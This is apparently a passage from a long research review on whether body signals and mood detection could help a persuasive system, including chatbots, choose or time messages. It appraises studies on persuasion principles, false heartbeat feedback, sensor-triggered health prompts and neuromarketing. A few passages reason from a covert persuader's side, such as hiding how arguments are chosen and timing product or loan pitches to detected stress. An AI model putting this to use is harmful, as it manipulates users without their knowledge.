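*Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles* (Spelt, Westerink and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people's bodies react differently to different persuasion tactics. Each of 56 people saw messages about oral care built on four classic principles: scarcity, commitment (people like to act in line with what they have already said or done), consensus (others are doing it) and authority. The team recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. These measurements differed between the messages and rest, but no principle produced a distinct pattern. People's reactions to a principle also didn't clearly match how susceptible to it they were on a questionnaire.

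Physical reactions did reflect overall susceptibility to some extent. People who scored as harder to persuade had larger changes in skin conductance and in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. This fits the meat experiment, where the more resistant people also reacted more strongly.

A persuasive system chooses its own tactic, so it doesn't need to detect the tactic from the listener's pulse. But if four quite different appeals all produce the same bodily reaction, that reaction probably reflects something general, such as attention, and is little help in judging how well a particular appeal is working. The group's earlier test also suggests this, since pushy wording angered people without a clear bodily sign of it.

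### Predicting who will change their mind

Spelt's group also followed 75 people who read messages about oral health, some about what they would gain from good care and others about what they would lose without it. The group measured attitudes, intentions and three weeks of behaviour. Bodily reactions predicted part of how individuals responded, but the messages caused no lasting change in attitudes or behaviour overall. The reactions therefore predicted individual differences around an average change of about zero, and some of those differences arise only because people answer the same question slightly differently on different days.

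Bakker, Schumacher and Rooduijn (2020) ran the largest test with political messages, reported in *Hot Politics?*. They showed 397 Dutch adults, some recruited at a cultural festival, four clips of about a minute each on topics such as immigration, climate change and the European Union. In each clip, an actor read a left-wing or right-wing text loosely based on real speeches. Electrodes measured skin conductance, as a sign of arousal, and activity in the frowning muscle above the eyebrow, as a sign of unpleasant feeling. In one part of the study, they also measured the smile muscle.

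People with more extreme views on an issue were more aroused by clips about it. People frowned more at clips they disagreed with, but did not smile more at clips they agreed with. These effects were small. Someone whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average frowned about 0.11 standard deviations more than average. If that figure is treated as a correlation and both quantities follow a bell curve, a system that guessed "disagrees more than most" whenever a person frowned more than most would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

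Bakker and colleagues then tested whether the bodily reactions were linked to changes of opinion. About three quarters of the answers moved by less than one step on a nine-step scale. People with higher arousal changed their opinions more, even when the analysis accounted for how anxious, angry or enthusiastic they said they felt. The bodily measures therefore contained some information that people's reports did not. Self-reported emotions were almost unrelated to the bodily measures, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.08.

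However, Bakker and colleagues counted the size of each change and ignored its direction, so someone who moved towards the clip's position counted the same as someone who moved away from it. A persuader who saw arousal rise would have some reason to think the listener's opinion was about to change, but would not know whether to press on or stop. Careless answering also adds to the measured change, so people can seem to have changed their minds when they haven't.

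In other experiments too, the message that got a stronger reaction did not get a better result. *Social Facilitation in Fear Appeals Creates Positive Affect* compared anti-obesity announcements with and without scenes of people eating in a group. The group scenes slowed viewers' hearts, which researchers usually read as a sign of attention. They also made viewers feel more positive and more confident that they could follow the advice, but reduced their intentions to eat healthily. A system that used heart rate to choose the announcement that got more attention would have picked the less effective one.

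*Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* comes closer to measuring real persuasion, because it relates people's bodily responses at key points in a story to whether they later gave money to charity. The researchers wrote that future work still had to replicate the study and test whether deliberately changing those responses would raise donations. Generous people may be more moved by stories, in which case a stronger response would predict giving without causing it.

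### When two bodies fall into step

Some psychologists study pairs of people rather than individuals. During a conversation, two people's heart rates or sweating often rise and fall together, and earlier work linked this synchrony to cooperation and empathy. If it also accompanied persuasion, a system could use it to track rapport throughout a conversation.

Ciminaghi and Balconi (2026), in *Exploratory Study of Autonomic Synchrony and Subjective Opinion Change*, measured heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance in 15 pairs of strangers trying to persuade each other on a moral question. They grouped the pairs by whether both people, one or neither felt their opinion had changed. Heart rate variability was less similar between partners when only one felt a change than when both did. Heart rate and skin conductance showed no such difference.

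With 15 pairs in three groups and three signals to compare, one difference could easily arise by chance. Even a solid result would leave open whether similar bodily signals help people agree or agreement makes the signals similar. The result would also be hard for an AI to use, since a chatbot has no heartbeat for the listener's to match. An AI could compare a listener's signals with those of other people who had heard the same argument, but that would measure shared attention rather than rapport with the speaker.

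### Matching the message to the emotion

Suppose e(m, s) is how far message m moves a person in state s, and p(s) is the share of listeners in that state. The most a persuader can gain from knowing the state is:

gain = Σ p(s) × max over m of e(m, s) − max over m of Σ p(s) × e(m, s)

The part before the minus sign is the average result when each listener gets the best message for their state. The part after it is the average result when everyone gets the single message that does best overall. In the earlier example with messages A and B, these were 9 and 8. The gain is zero if one message is best in every state, even if the state matters a great deal in other ways. For example, if a bad mood halved the effect of every message, the persuader would still have no reason to switch messages.

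An experimenter can test this without sensors by putting people into a known state, giving them different messages and seeing whether the best message depends on the state. In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion* (2004), DeSteno, Petty and colleagues made students sad or angry and then had them read a case for raising taxes. One version emphasized sad things that would happen without the money, and another emphasized infuriating ones. The sad version worked better on sad students, and the angry version worked better on angry students.

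Their explanation is that an emotion makes events of the same kind seem more likely. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) had earlier found that sadness raised people's estimates of how likely sad events were, and anger raised their estimates for angering ones. Many theories of attitudes treat the force of an argument as the likelihood of a consequence multiplied by how much the person cares about it. If anger raises the perceived chance of some injustice from 40% to 50%, an argument that the tax would prevent that injustice becomes a quarter stronger.

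This is the best evidence for state-dependent effects, and in principle a persuader could use it, but only with a sensor that can tell sadness from anger. Both are unpleasant, so a device that only separated pleasant from unpleasant feelings could not distinguish them, and wearables do poorly when they have to judge valence and arousal together. The experimenters did not need a sensor because they knew which emotion they had induced in each student.

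The true effect may be smaller than the 2004 paper reported. Both experiments in the paper found the matching effect, but the same team ran them, long before psychologists commonly registered their predictions in advance. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments in 2015, the effects were on average about half as large as in the originals. An independent repetition of the tax experiment with several hundred people would be cheap and would help answer this question more than another emotion detector would.

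Research on mood, as opposed to specific emotions, gives a stronger reason for caution. In 1994, Duane Wegener, Richard Petty and David Klein found that, among people who enjoy thinking hard, messages about gains worked better on happy people and messages about losses worked better on sad people. *Affect, Framing, and Persuasion* used health messages to test whether this held when the loss was serious, and found the opposite. People in a good mood responded more to losses, and people in a bad mood responded more to gains. A system that followed the 1994 finding would have sent the less persuasive message in both moods.

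Both patterns can be explained after the fact. Sadness may make losses seem likely, or it may make people avoid hearing about them, while people in a good mood can tolerate bad news. But a persuader has to know beforehand which effect will be stronger.

### The same emotion can push either way

Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, explain much of this inconsistency by how hard a person is thinking. When people think little, a feeling carries over to whatever is in front of them, so a good mood makes them like it more. When people think hard, they may consider whether the feeling is a good reason to agree, or it may bias their thoughts without their noticing. Between these extremes, emotion can also change how much people think.

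In one experiment, people watched a humorous or a neutral television programme that contained an advertisement for a pen. Some expected to choose a pen as a gift afterwards, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement, and the rest expected to choose coffee. The humorous programme made both groups like the pen more, in the pen group by making their thoughts more favourable and in the coffee group without changing their thoughts.

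In another study, people who had been made happy or sad read a happy or a sad story. The sad readers rated the sad story more highly than the happy readers did, apparently because a sad story is supposed to make people sad. If they had been paying little attention, their sadness would probably have lowered their rating.

So a persuader who learns that a listener is sad also needs to know how hard the listener is thinking and whether they regard the sadness as relevant. Petty and Briñol use the example of a bank with a disorienting lobby that makes customers queasy. A customer who answers a survey without much thought may report disliking the bank, but one who stops to think may realise that the lobby is to blame and that the bank pays the best interest in town. Similarly, DeSteno and colleagues found in 2000 that the bias in people's estimates could reverse if the source of their emotion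 was obvious and they were trying to be accurate.

A person who knows that the system picked a gloomy argument because they were feeling gloomy can discount the feeling, and perhaps overcorrect. This gives a persuader one more reason to hide how it chooses arguments.

### Persuading people with a false heartbeat

Since the 1960s, psychologists have also run experiments that changed what people believed about their bodies. They played a recording of a racing heartbeat and told the listener it was their own. In general, people who thought a message had aroused them accepted it more. One explanation, based on the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, is that people partly infer their attitudes by observing themselves, so someone who believes their heart is pounding may conclude that the argument is persuading them.

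In a 1974 experiment, Giesen and Hendrick found that strong false feedback during a message about pesticides persuaded people more than weak feedback did, whether a dial labelled the feeling pleasant or unpleasant. Their participants had little interest in pesticides, so Beck and Davis tested a topic that people cared about in *The Effects of False Physiological Feedback and Subject Relevance Upon Belief Acceptance* (1982). They showed an anti-smoking slide show of about five minutes to 120 smokers and 120 non-smokers. Some heard a fake heartbeat through headphones, which peaked at 80, 114 or 140 beats a minute depending on the group. Some watched a needle move to the "pleasant" or "unpleasant" side of a dial.

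The results for people without a dial are below. Scores run from 10 to 50, and higher scores mean more agreement with the slides.

| | No heartbeat | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 38.8 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| Smokers | 44.3 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 40.3 |

A fake heartbeat made non-smokers agree more, by up to 13 points on a scale converted to 0–100. Smokers seemed to agree less, but that drop was not statistically significant. Smokers who saw only an "unpleasant" dial agreed significantly less than smokers who saw nothing. Beck and Davis suggest that smokers resisted this attempt to influence them because they had already met many others.

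Each cell of the table holds only about ten people, and both patterns depend heavily on the left-hand column, where people received no feedback. Surprisingly, smokers in that column agreed more than non-smokers that smoking is harmful. If those two small groups happened to be unusual, most of the apparent effect of the heartbeat would disappear.

If the effect is real, it is a different route to persuasion from the one most warnings describe. It works by showing people a reading, which can be invented, so it does not require accurate sensors. A watch or a pair of glasses could display a pulse that climbs while an advertisement plays. A covert system, such as the Adelaide University chatbot that was instructed never to mention its readings, cannot use this method. False feedback also did not reliably help persuade people with a stake in the subject, whom a persuader would most like to reach.

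### Thirty messages in three moods

The most direct test of whether mood changes which message works is *The role of mood in shaping reactions to smoking cessation messages* (2024). Stevens, Lee and colleagues studied whether a service that texts smokers should fit its messages to their mood. They randomly assigned 600 American smokers to a good, bad or neutral mood, and analysed the 567 with complete data. Each smoker saw 30 messages about quitting, each preceded by a picture chosen to produce the assigned mood, such as a baby, a gun or a household object. After every message, they rated how motivated they were to quit, how receptive they were to the message and how relevant it was to them.

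In the study by Stevens and colleagues, the same message had the highest combined rating in all three moods. It told smokers that stress is normal when quitting and suggested talking to a doctor or friend. This result gives little support to their conclusion that the best messages varied by mood and that mood-tailored messages may work better.

The paper reports the average rating of every message in every mood, so we can calculate how much a perfect mood detector would have raised ratings. The table compares sending everyone the best message overall with sending people the best message for their mood, assuming the three moods are equally common.

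| Rating | Best single message | Best message for each mood | Gain on a 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to quit (1 to 10) | 6.33 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Receptivity (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.93 | Less than 0.1 |
| Relevance (1 to 7) | 4.97 | 5.00 | 0.4 |

Even these gains are probably overestimates, because they come from picking the best messages after seeing the scores. Some of their lead is luck and would disappear in a new group of smokers.

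Smokers in a good mood reported more motivation than smokers in a bad mood after every one of the 30 messages, by an average of 0.67 on the ten-point scale, or about 7 points out of 100. Some of that gap may arise because cheerful people give higher ratings in general. If the effect is real, it could help decide when to send a message but not which one to send, because the gap was similar for all 30, ranging from 0.35 to 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Differences between the messages were three times as large, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

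The rankings in the paper look more sensitive to mood for two reasons. First, Stevens and colleagues combined the ratings with heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking from a separate group of 42 smokers, or 13 to 15 per mood. For some messages, only two people in a mood group had a measurable skin response. Second, rankings exaggerate small differences, since 30 messages with nearly equal scores are still ranked from 1 to 30.

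The good-mood rankings also seem to contain an error. A message that smoking a pack a day for ten years costs nearly $25,000 tied for first in the good mood but came 17th in the bad mood. Its first place depended partly on ranking sixth on ratings. But its combined ratings in the good mood were the third lowest of the 30 messages, so under the paper's scoring rule it should have ranked 28th on ratings.

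### How large the effect could be

The smoking experiment probably understates what a persuader could achieve. Its messages had all done well with smokers already, none was written to suit a mood, and a picture of a baby or a gun shifts mood only mildly. DeSteno and colleagues wrote their messages to fit the emotion, and a language model could do the same in seconds.

A language model could also write many messages that are about equally good on average. The smoking data allow a rough estimate of how much matching messages to mood would help in that case. If all 30 messages had been equally good overall, and the differences in how mood changed their effects were all real, choosing the best message for each mood would have raised motivation by about 0.15 on the ten-point scale, or 1.6 points out of 100. Some of those differences are certainly noise, so the true gain for these messages would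 be lower. In the experiment, the best message beat the average one by about 8 points, with no need to know anyone's mood.

The tax experiment suggests that messages written for a specific emotion could do better than 1.6 points. A gain of several points is plausible for people in a strong emotion that the system has identified correctly. But most people are in no strong emotion most of the time, and a system that confuses anger with sadness would lose part of the gain. Research on other features of messages also gives little reason to expect large gains. *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication* reports that a systematic review of randomised trials found that many persuasive features of vaccine messages had limited effects on attitudes and intentions.

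All of these experiments set the emotion first and then chose a message. A closed loop could also present a message first and then adapt to the body's reaction, which is the reactivity-based adaptation that *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology* proposed but did not test. Such a system would need a rule for responding to a jump in arousal. Resistant people react more strongly, which is a reason to drop the argument. But Bakker and colleagues found that people who were more aroused also changed their opinions more, so the system might drop arguments that were starting to work. Continuing with the argument is also risky, because some of those people were moving away from the message. To choose between these responses, the system would need to know which way a person's opinion was moving, and the simplest way to find out is to ask.

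## Whether timing a message by bodily state makes it work better

Even if a system cannot find better words for a stressed listener, it might choose a better time to reach them. Health researchers have tested this idea in daily life with just-in-time adaptive interventions. A phone or wearable monitors a person and sends a short prompt, such as a breathing exercise or a reminder of why they wanted to stop smoking, when the person seems to need it. The trigger can be a body signal, a location, the time of day, or the person's answer to a question.

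The trials measure stress, smoking and exercise rather than opinions, but they are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a sensor can pick a good moment to influence someone.

### How a micro-randomised trial works

An ordinary trial gives the app to half the participants. If they do better than the rest, the app helps, but nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from its timing. A micro-randomised trial instead randomises whether each participant gets a prompt at each of many moments. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes one such trial, MARS, which tested prompts over ten days in people trying to stop smoking.

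1. The researchers set decision points, which are the moments when the app could send a prompt. MARS had six a day, about two hours apart.
2. At each decision point, the phone checks whether a prompt would be appropriate. In MARS, it skipped people who were driving or had switched on privacy mode.
3. If the moment is eligible, chance decides whether the phone sends a prompt.
4. The phone then records a short-term outcome, such as mood or smoking over the next few minutes or hours, whether or not it sent anything.
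5. Analysts compare the outcomes after prompts with the outcomes after no prompt.

Because prompts are randomly assigned, moments with and without a prompt are alike on average in everything that came before. Each person has both kinds of moment, so fixed differences between people don't distort the comparison. Each person is often randomized hundreds of times, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021).

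To find out what a sensor contributes, analysts also need to know whether prompts work better at the moments it flags. Let τ₁ be the average effect of a prompt at flagged moments, τ₀ the effect at all other moments, and q the share of moments that the sensor flags. Prompts at random moments have an average effect of qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀, and prompts sent only at flagged moments have an effect of τ₁. The difference is:

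gain from the sensor = (1 − q) × (τ₁ − τ₀)

Suppose a prompt improves the outcome by 6 points at flagged moments and 4 points at others, and the sensor flags 30% of moments. Using the sensor then adds 1.4 points per prompt compared with prompting at random moments. This figure already includes the effect of the sensor's mistakes, since τ₁ is the effect whenever the sensor indicates stress, rightly or wrongly. If prompts work equally well at all moments, the sensor adds nothing.

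The gain from timing is hard to measure because it depends on the difference between a prompt's effect at moments the sensor flags and its effect at other moments. Even if the sensor flags half of all moments and a prompt is sent at random half the time, the margin of error for that difference is twice as wide as for a prompt's average effect. A trial therefore needs about four times as many randomisations to measure the difference as precisely, and more if flagged moments are rare.

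### Sense2Stop

Sense2Stop, a trial in Chicago, was designed to measure this difference (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021). The plan was for 75 smokers to wear a chest band that recorded heartbeat and breathing, plus motion sensors on both wrists, for four days before they quit and ten days afterwards. Phone software would estimate, minute by minute, whether each person was probably stressed. The phone would then either suggest one of three stress-management apps or not, at random.

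Battalio and colleagues saw reasons why stress could make a prompt either more or less effective. A stressed smoker is more likely to relapse and so needs the prompt more, but stress also takes up attention, so they may be less able to use it. They predicted that the greater need would outweigh the reduced attention, and that prompts would reduce later stress more when people were already stressed.

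*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) explains how the trial would divide prompts between times of stress and other times. The software would decide every minute whether to send a prompt, for up to ten hours a day, giving each person up to 600 decision points a day. It would aim for an average of 1.5 prompts a day during stress and 1.5 at other times, so that the more common state would not receive nearly all of them. Over ten days, the whole group would receive at most about 2,250 prompts.

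The main outcome was whether the person was stressed during the next two hours, as determined by the same software that had classified the moments. In earlier field studies, the software's median F1 scores against people's own reports of stress were between 0.65 and 0.72. The team based the number of participants on studies of detection accuracy, because no method yet existed for calculating how many people such a trial needed.

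The last participant finished in August 2019, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, but no paper reporting the main result seems to have appeared. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*, which analysed the days before people quit smoking, had enough sensor data for only 45 of the 75 participants. If a similar share lacked enough data after the quit date, even a fairly large benefit from timing could have gone undetected.

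### When the detector misses its moments

A later trial, *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), used the same chest sensors and stress software with 38 people who were trying to quit smoking. The researchers planned to send mindfulness exercises and encouraging messages when the sensors detected distress or smoking, and also at calmer times. But the distress detector was too strict, and the smoking detector had the wrong settings for the wrist sensors. Of the 704 questionnaires that the most engaged participants completed, six followed detected distress and five followed detected smoking.

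The team had to drop those moments, so the trial compared prompts with no prompts at fairly ordinary times. Among the 16 people who used the system as intended, negative feelings in the final week averaged 1.98 after a prompt and 2.07 without one on a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of about 2% of the scale's range. This was the only statistically significant result among 27 comparisons (nine outcomes in three periods). If the comparisons were independent and the prompts had no effect, at least one would pass the team's threshold about a third of the time.

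### Sensor-chosen moments against random ones

Only two trials seem to have compared sensor-chosen moments with random ones and reported the result. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, 2025) describes both trials, which come from the University of Graz. Healthy adults, mostly students, wore a sensor that recorded their heartbeat and movement. The first day's recordings showed how each person's heart rate variability fell as they moved more. Over the next three days, the software sent a prompt when, in 13 of the last 28 minutes, variability was clearly lower than the person's movement would predict. The phone also sent prompts at random times.

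After each prompt, people rated their stress, did a one-minute exercise, and rated their stress again. In the first study, the exercise was slow breathing. In the second, it was either paying attention to their breathing or focusing on a nearby object.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 60 | 50 |
| Prompts sent | 2,571 | 2,174 |
| Prompts answered in full | 69% | 60% |
| People who got any heart-triggered prompt | 20 | 44 |
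| Average fall in stress (1 to 5 scale) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Did stress fall more after heart-triggered prompts? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Extra rise in heart rate variability after heart-triggered prompts | About 13% | About 9% |

People's stress ratings fell by 2 or 3 points out of 100 after the exercises, whether the sensor or a random timer had triggered the prompt. The same was true of ruminative thoughts. Some of the drop may not be due to the exercises, because the trials had no condition in which people rated themselves twice without doing an exercise.

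The first study can't rule out that timing prompts with the sensor helps. Only about a tenth of its prompts were heart-triggered, and the reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.17 on the stress scale. The sensor could have doubled the benefit or removed it, and the trial would not have detected either change. The second study had about three times as many heart-triggered prompts and also found no advantage for them, but it was small too.

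Heart rate variability recovered more after the heart-triggered prompts. Some recovery is likely even without a prompt, because the trigger depends on unusually low readings, which tend to return to normal on their own. To check this, Schwerdtfeger looked at moments that met the trigger rule but produced no prompt, for example because the phone had sent one within the past hour. Variability rose less after these moments, but some of them came soon after an earlier exercise, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Randomly withholding half of the heart-triggered prompts would have made it fair.

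Even at face value, timing by sensor increased the benefit only for the heart measure the sensor tracked, not for people's feelings. A persuader using a heart-based trigger would have to assume that it also picks out moments when people are easier to convince.

Other trials used sensors to trigger prompts but had no randomly timed prompts for comparison. Bögemann, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions*, combined wristband readings with questionnaires for 176 young people at five sites, partly because body signals alone could not distinguish stress from excitement. The system triggered 1.6 exercises a day, and people completed 43% of them. The paper tests only whether the system was workable and leaves its effects on mental health to a later paper.

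*Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, 2026) followed 46 employees for six weeks. They reported less chronic stress by the end, but one heart measure shifted toward more stress, and the study had no control group. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* is the protocol for a trial of 213 people. Its control group gets general stress-management material rather than randomly timed exercises, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show that timing had caused it.

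### Timing without body signals

A phone already has the time, the person's location and a record of how they use the device, and an app can ask them how they feel. To be useful, a body sensor has to time messages better than an app could with that information.

Some of the strongest results come from these cheaper triggers. Quit Sense, a phone app, learns the situations in which a person smokes and offers support when they return to a place they associate with smoking. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, 209 smokers received either a referral to the National Health Service's stop-smoking website or the same referral plus the app. Six months later, saliva tests confirmed that 11.5% of the app group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 2.9% of those given only the referral. The app group had only 12 successes, so the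 true difference could be much smaller.

The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center tested an app called Smart-T with 454 low-income smokers. The app asked people up to five times a day about their mood, stress and urges to smoke, then calculated a risk score and sent advice to match. After six months, its users were significantly more likely to have quit than users of QuitGuide, another stop-smoking app. Neither trial isolates the value of timing, because the comparison groups didn't get the same messages at other times. They do show that an app can be effective without reading the body.

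*The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested timing more directly by randomising the time of day at which messages were sent. In Phase 1, messages sent between 3 and 6 pm improved mood more than messages sent between 9 am and noon. Timing messages by the clock is free and made a detectable difference here, whereas the heart sensor in Graz made none to how people felt.

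*Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020) randomized whether a machine-learning model or a random timer chose when a coaching chatbot sent messages about walking. The model used phone data about the person's situation and no body signals. People were up to 40% more receptive at the moments it chose, meaning more likely to respond and engage. People can respond to a message without being persuaded by it, but a message can't persuade them unless they read it.

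Part of the reason may be that people often ignore a prompt because of what they are doing rather than how they feel. In *Designing for the Moment* (2026), the reasons people gave for skipping one-minute activities included meetings, commutes, being in the wrong place, lacking equipment, and expecting the activity to take more effort than promised. One participant got a breathing exercise while working at a medical clinic. A pulse reading would not have shown that the participant was at work, but a calendar or location data might have.

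Meta-analyses differ widely on how well these interventions work. *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)* pooled 33 studies and found that the interventions beat other treatments by 0.89 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the intervention group ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. Later trials for depression, anxiety and well-being suggest a much smaller effect, about 0.15 standard deviations across 23 studies, which would put the average person ahead of only 56%.

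These figures measure whole apps, including their advice, reminders and novelty. *Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness* (2023) addresses sensing more directly, comparing studies that collected data passively, such as from a device, with studies that asked people questions. The method made no detectable difference to how well the interventions worked. People in the passive studies were more likely to stay in the intervention than people in studies that combined both methods, probably because sensors are less tiresome than questionnaires. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about timing, but it gives no sign that sensing works better than asking.

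### How prompts wear out

Prompts can quickly lose their effect, even when they are suited to a person's circumstances. In a six-week micro-randomised trial of the walking app HeartSteps, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues randomised whether each of 44 adults received an activity suggestion, up to five times a day. The app tailored its suggestions to the weather, time and place. At the start of the study, a suggestion increased people's steps over the next half hour by 66%, but the average increase over the six weeks was only 14%.

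Prompts can also become counterproductive. *Estimating Time-Varying Direct and Indirect Causal Excursion Effects with Longitudinal Binary Outcomes* (2022) analyses notifications in a long study that asked people to report their mood daily. For the first 50 days, notifications did not significantly affect whether people completed the survey. In the second half of the study, people were less likely to complete it after a notification than without one.

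Some benefits last. In the text-message trial, mood improvements were largest in the first two or three weeks but continued for the rest of the study. Vinci and colleagues found their one significant effect in the final week, and suggested that people may need practice before mindfulness exercises help. A persuasive message usually gives the listener nothing to practise, so its effect is more likely to fade, as it did with the walking suggestions.

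Fading is also the best argument for good timing. Each extra prompt makes the next one less welcome, so a sensor that let a system send three well-timed messages instead of ten could keep them effective for longer. None of these trials tested whether a sensor slows the fading. That would take months of sending random prompts to one group and sensor-triggered prompts to another of the same size.

### From wanted help to unwanted persuasion

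Prompts in health trials probably have larger effects than similar prompts that people don't want. Everyone in these trials had volunteered, and many were trying hard to change, but they still ignored a large share of the prompts. In *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024), people took up 51% of the 1,207 short stress exercises a chatbot offered. Someone who hasn't asked for a message has even less reason to open it or go along with it. Volunteers may also report feeling better because they know the researchers hope they will.

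Other differences mean the trials could underestimate what a persuader might gain from timing. A one-minute breathing exercise is a much weaker intervention than a nine-minute argument with a capable chatbot. If a well-chosen moment makes any message 20% more effective, and the sensor flags 30% of moments, timing adds about 0.3 points to a prompt with a 2-point effect but 1.1 points to a conversation with an 8-point effect. The trials so far are too small to distinguish a 20% boost from none. The Graz students were also fairly relaxed, averaging about 2 on the five-point stress scale, so there were few stressful moments for a sensor to detect.

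A chatbot also causes much less disruption, because people are already talking to it. It would have fewer moments to choose from, but it could still decide when in the conversation to bring up a product, or wait for another day.

The biggest uncertainty is whether bodily stress makes people easier or harder to persuade. Health researchers had a reason to expect timing to help, since a stressed person has a use for a stress exercise, but the Graz trials found no benefit to how people felt. Political arguments have no similar connection to a racing heart. Ads for cigarettes, snacks or high-interest loans might, if the product promises relief from whatever the sensor has detected. Timing by body signals could matter more for those products than for breathing exercises, but these trials didn't test sales messages.

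## What neuromarketing has been shown to add

Neuromarketing measures brain and body responses to adverts, packaging and products. It doesn't adapt a message to each viewer, but it tests whether these responses show how well a message works, and whether they show more than people would say if asked. A persuasive system with sensors would depend on both.

Neuromarketers can claim three different achievements. The most modest is describing a reaction, such as showing that viewers sweat more during exciting commercials. A harder one is forecasting a market from a small group's reactions, which researchers call neuroforecasting when the measurements come from the brain and the forecast concerns a separate, larger population. The hardest is causing more sales, meaning that a company sells more with the measurements than it would have without them. Most published successes are forecasts, and an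 accurate forecast of sales doesn't increase them.

### Seventeen measures and 26 adverts

The broadest comparison of methods is *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues, 2015). The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, started the project, and six companies funded it. The team showed 37 television adverts, each 30 seconds long, to 277 people in four groups. The first group, of 186, answered survey questions, and some of them also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to infer whether people link an image with good or bad words. In the second group, of 29, the team recorded eye movements, pulse, breathing and skin conductance. Another 29 people wore EEG electrodes, and the remaining 33 had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain.

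The researchers had sales data or estimates for 26 of the adverts, from five companies. They used these to work out each advert's elasticity, the percentage change in sales for 1% more advertising. The positive, statistically significant estimates averaged 0.14, so 10% more advertising raised sales by about 1.4%.

They then looked for measures that explained why some adverts had higher elasticities than others. When they tried each method on its own, surveys were by far the best predictor. Next they added each of the other methods to the surveys. The table uses adjusted R², the share of variation in elasticity that a model accounts for, minus a penalty for every extra measure. A model with only the surveys and allowances for differences between companies reached about 0.54.

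| Added to the surveys | People analysed | Adjusted R² | Change from surveys alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit association test | 58 | 0.58 | +8% | 0.47 |
| Eye tracking | 29 | 0.50 | −7% | 0.39 |
| EEG | 29 | 0.52 | −3% | 0.40 |
| Pulse, breathing and skin conductance | 29 | 0.38 | −30% | 0.95 |
| fMRI | 29 | 0.86 | +59% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a result this strong if the method added nothing, and only fMRI falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement from fMRI came from the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is active when people anticipate a reward. Based on the paper's coefficients, an advert that produced one standard deviation more activity there than the average advert would have an elasticity of about 0.16 instead of 0.14.

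Pulse and skin conductance, which a watch can record, did not improve on the surveys' predictions. Eye tracking and EEG were moderate predictors when the team left the surveys out, so they probably detected something real that viewers had also reported. A persuader that can ask its listener questions would be in the same position as an advertiser with a survey.

Venkatraman and colleagues chose 17 measures to analyze, 13 of them from outside the surveys. If none of the 13 were linked to sales, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, at least one would pass about half the time. The ventral striatum finding is more credible than that suggests, because in 2012 Gregory Berns and Sara Moore had found that activity in the same region, in 27 adolescents listening to song clips, predicted how well the songs later sold. But multiplying the p-value for fMRI by five, to allow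 for the five methods, gives 0.055, just above the 0.05 threshold.

The larger problem is that the model with fMRI estimates 19 coefficients from only 26 adverts, and the researchers did not test it on adverts outside those 26. Some of the survey results are also odd. Adverts that viewers recognised better had lower elasticities, other things being equal, and stronger purchase intent went with higher elasticity at some companies and lower elasticity at another. The surveys' lead may therefore be partly luck as well.

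A sample this small can also hide real effects. The margin of error for skin conductance is wide enough to include an effect as large as the ventral striatum's. Venkatraman and colleagues averaged each signal over the whole 30 seconds, although pulse, sweat and EEG may be better at detecting responses to particular moments. They did not analyse pupil size because the adverts varied in brightness.

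### More viewers, fewer adverts

In *The heart, brain, and body of marketing* (2022), Baldo, Viswanathan and colleagues recorded heart activity, skin conductance and EEG from 93 volunteers in New York as they viewed 20 television adverts, 49 emotional images and 16 intense video clips. Two of the four authors worked at Ipsos, a market research company that tests adverts for clients.

The measurements tracked people's reactions well. Across the 20 adverts, average skin conductance had a correlation of 0.81 with how exciting viewers said the adverts were. Hearts slowed more for unpleasant material, with correlations of −0.54 for images and −0.87 for video clips, so pulse can carry some information about how pleasant people find something. However, the correlation disappeared for the adverts, none of which was really unpleasant. Each data point was also an average over more than 80 people, which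 removes most of the noise in any one person's heartbeat, whereas a chatbot has only one listener to measure.

Forecasting how effective the adverts would be was harder. For 15 of them, Ipsos had an effectiveness score from earlier surveys of other people, which combined how well they remembered the brand with how much the advert increased their intention to buy. Heart-rate slowing and frontal alpha asymmetry each had a correlation of about 0.45 with this score. Frontal alpha asymmetry is a difference between the left and right sides of the EEG that many researchers treat as a sign of wanting to approach something. Skin conductance, which had closely tracked excitement, had a correlation of −0.14 with the score.

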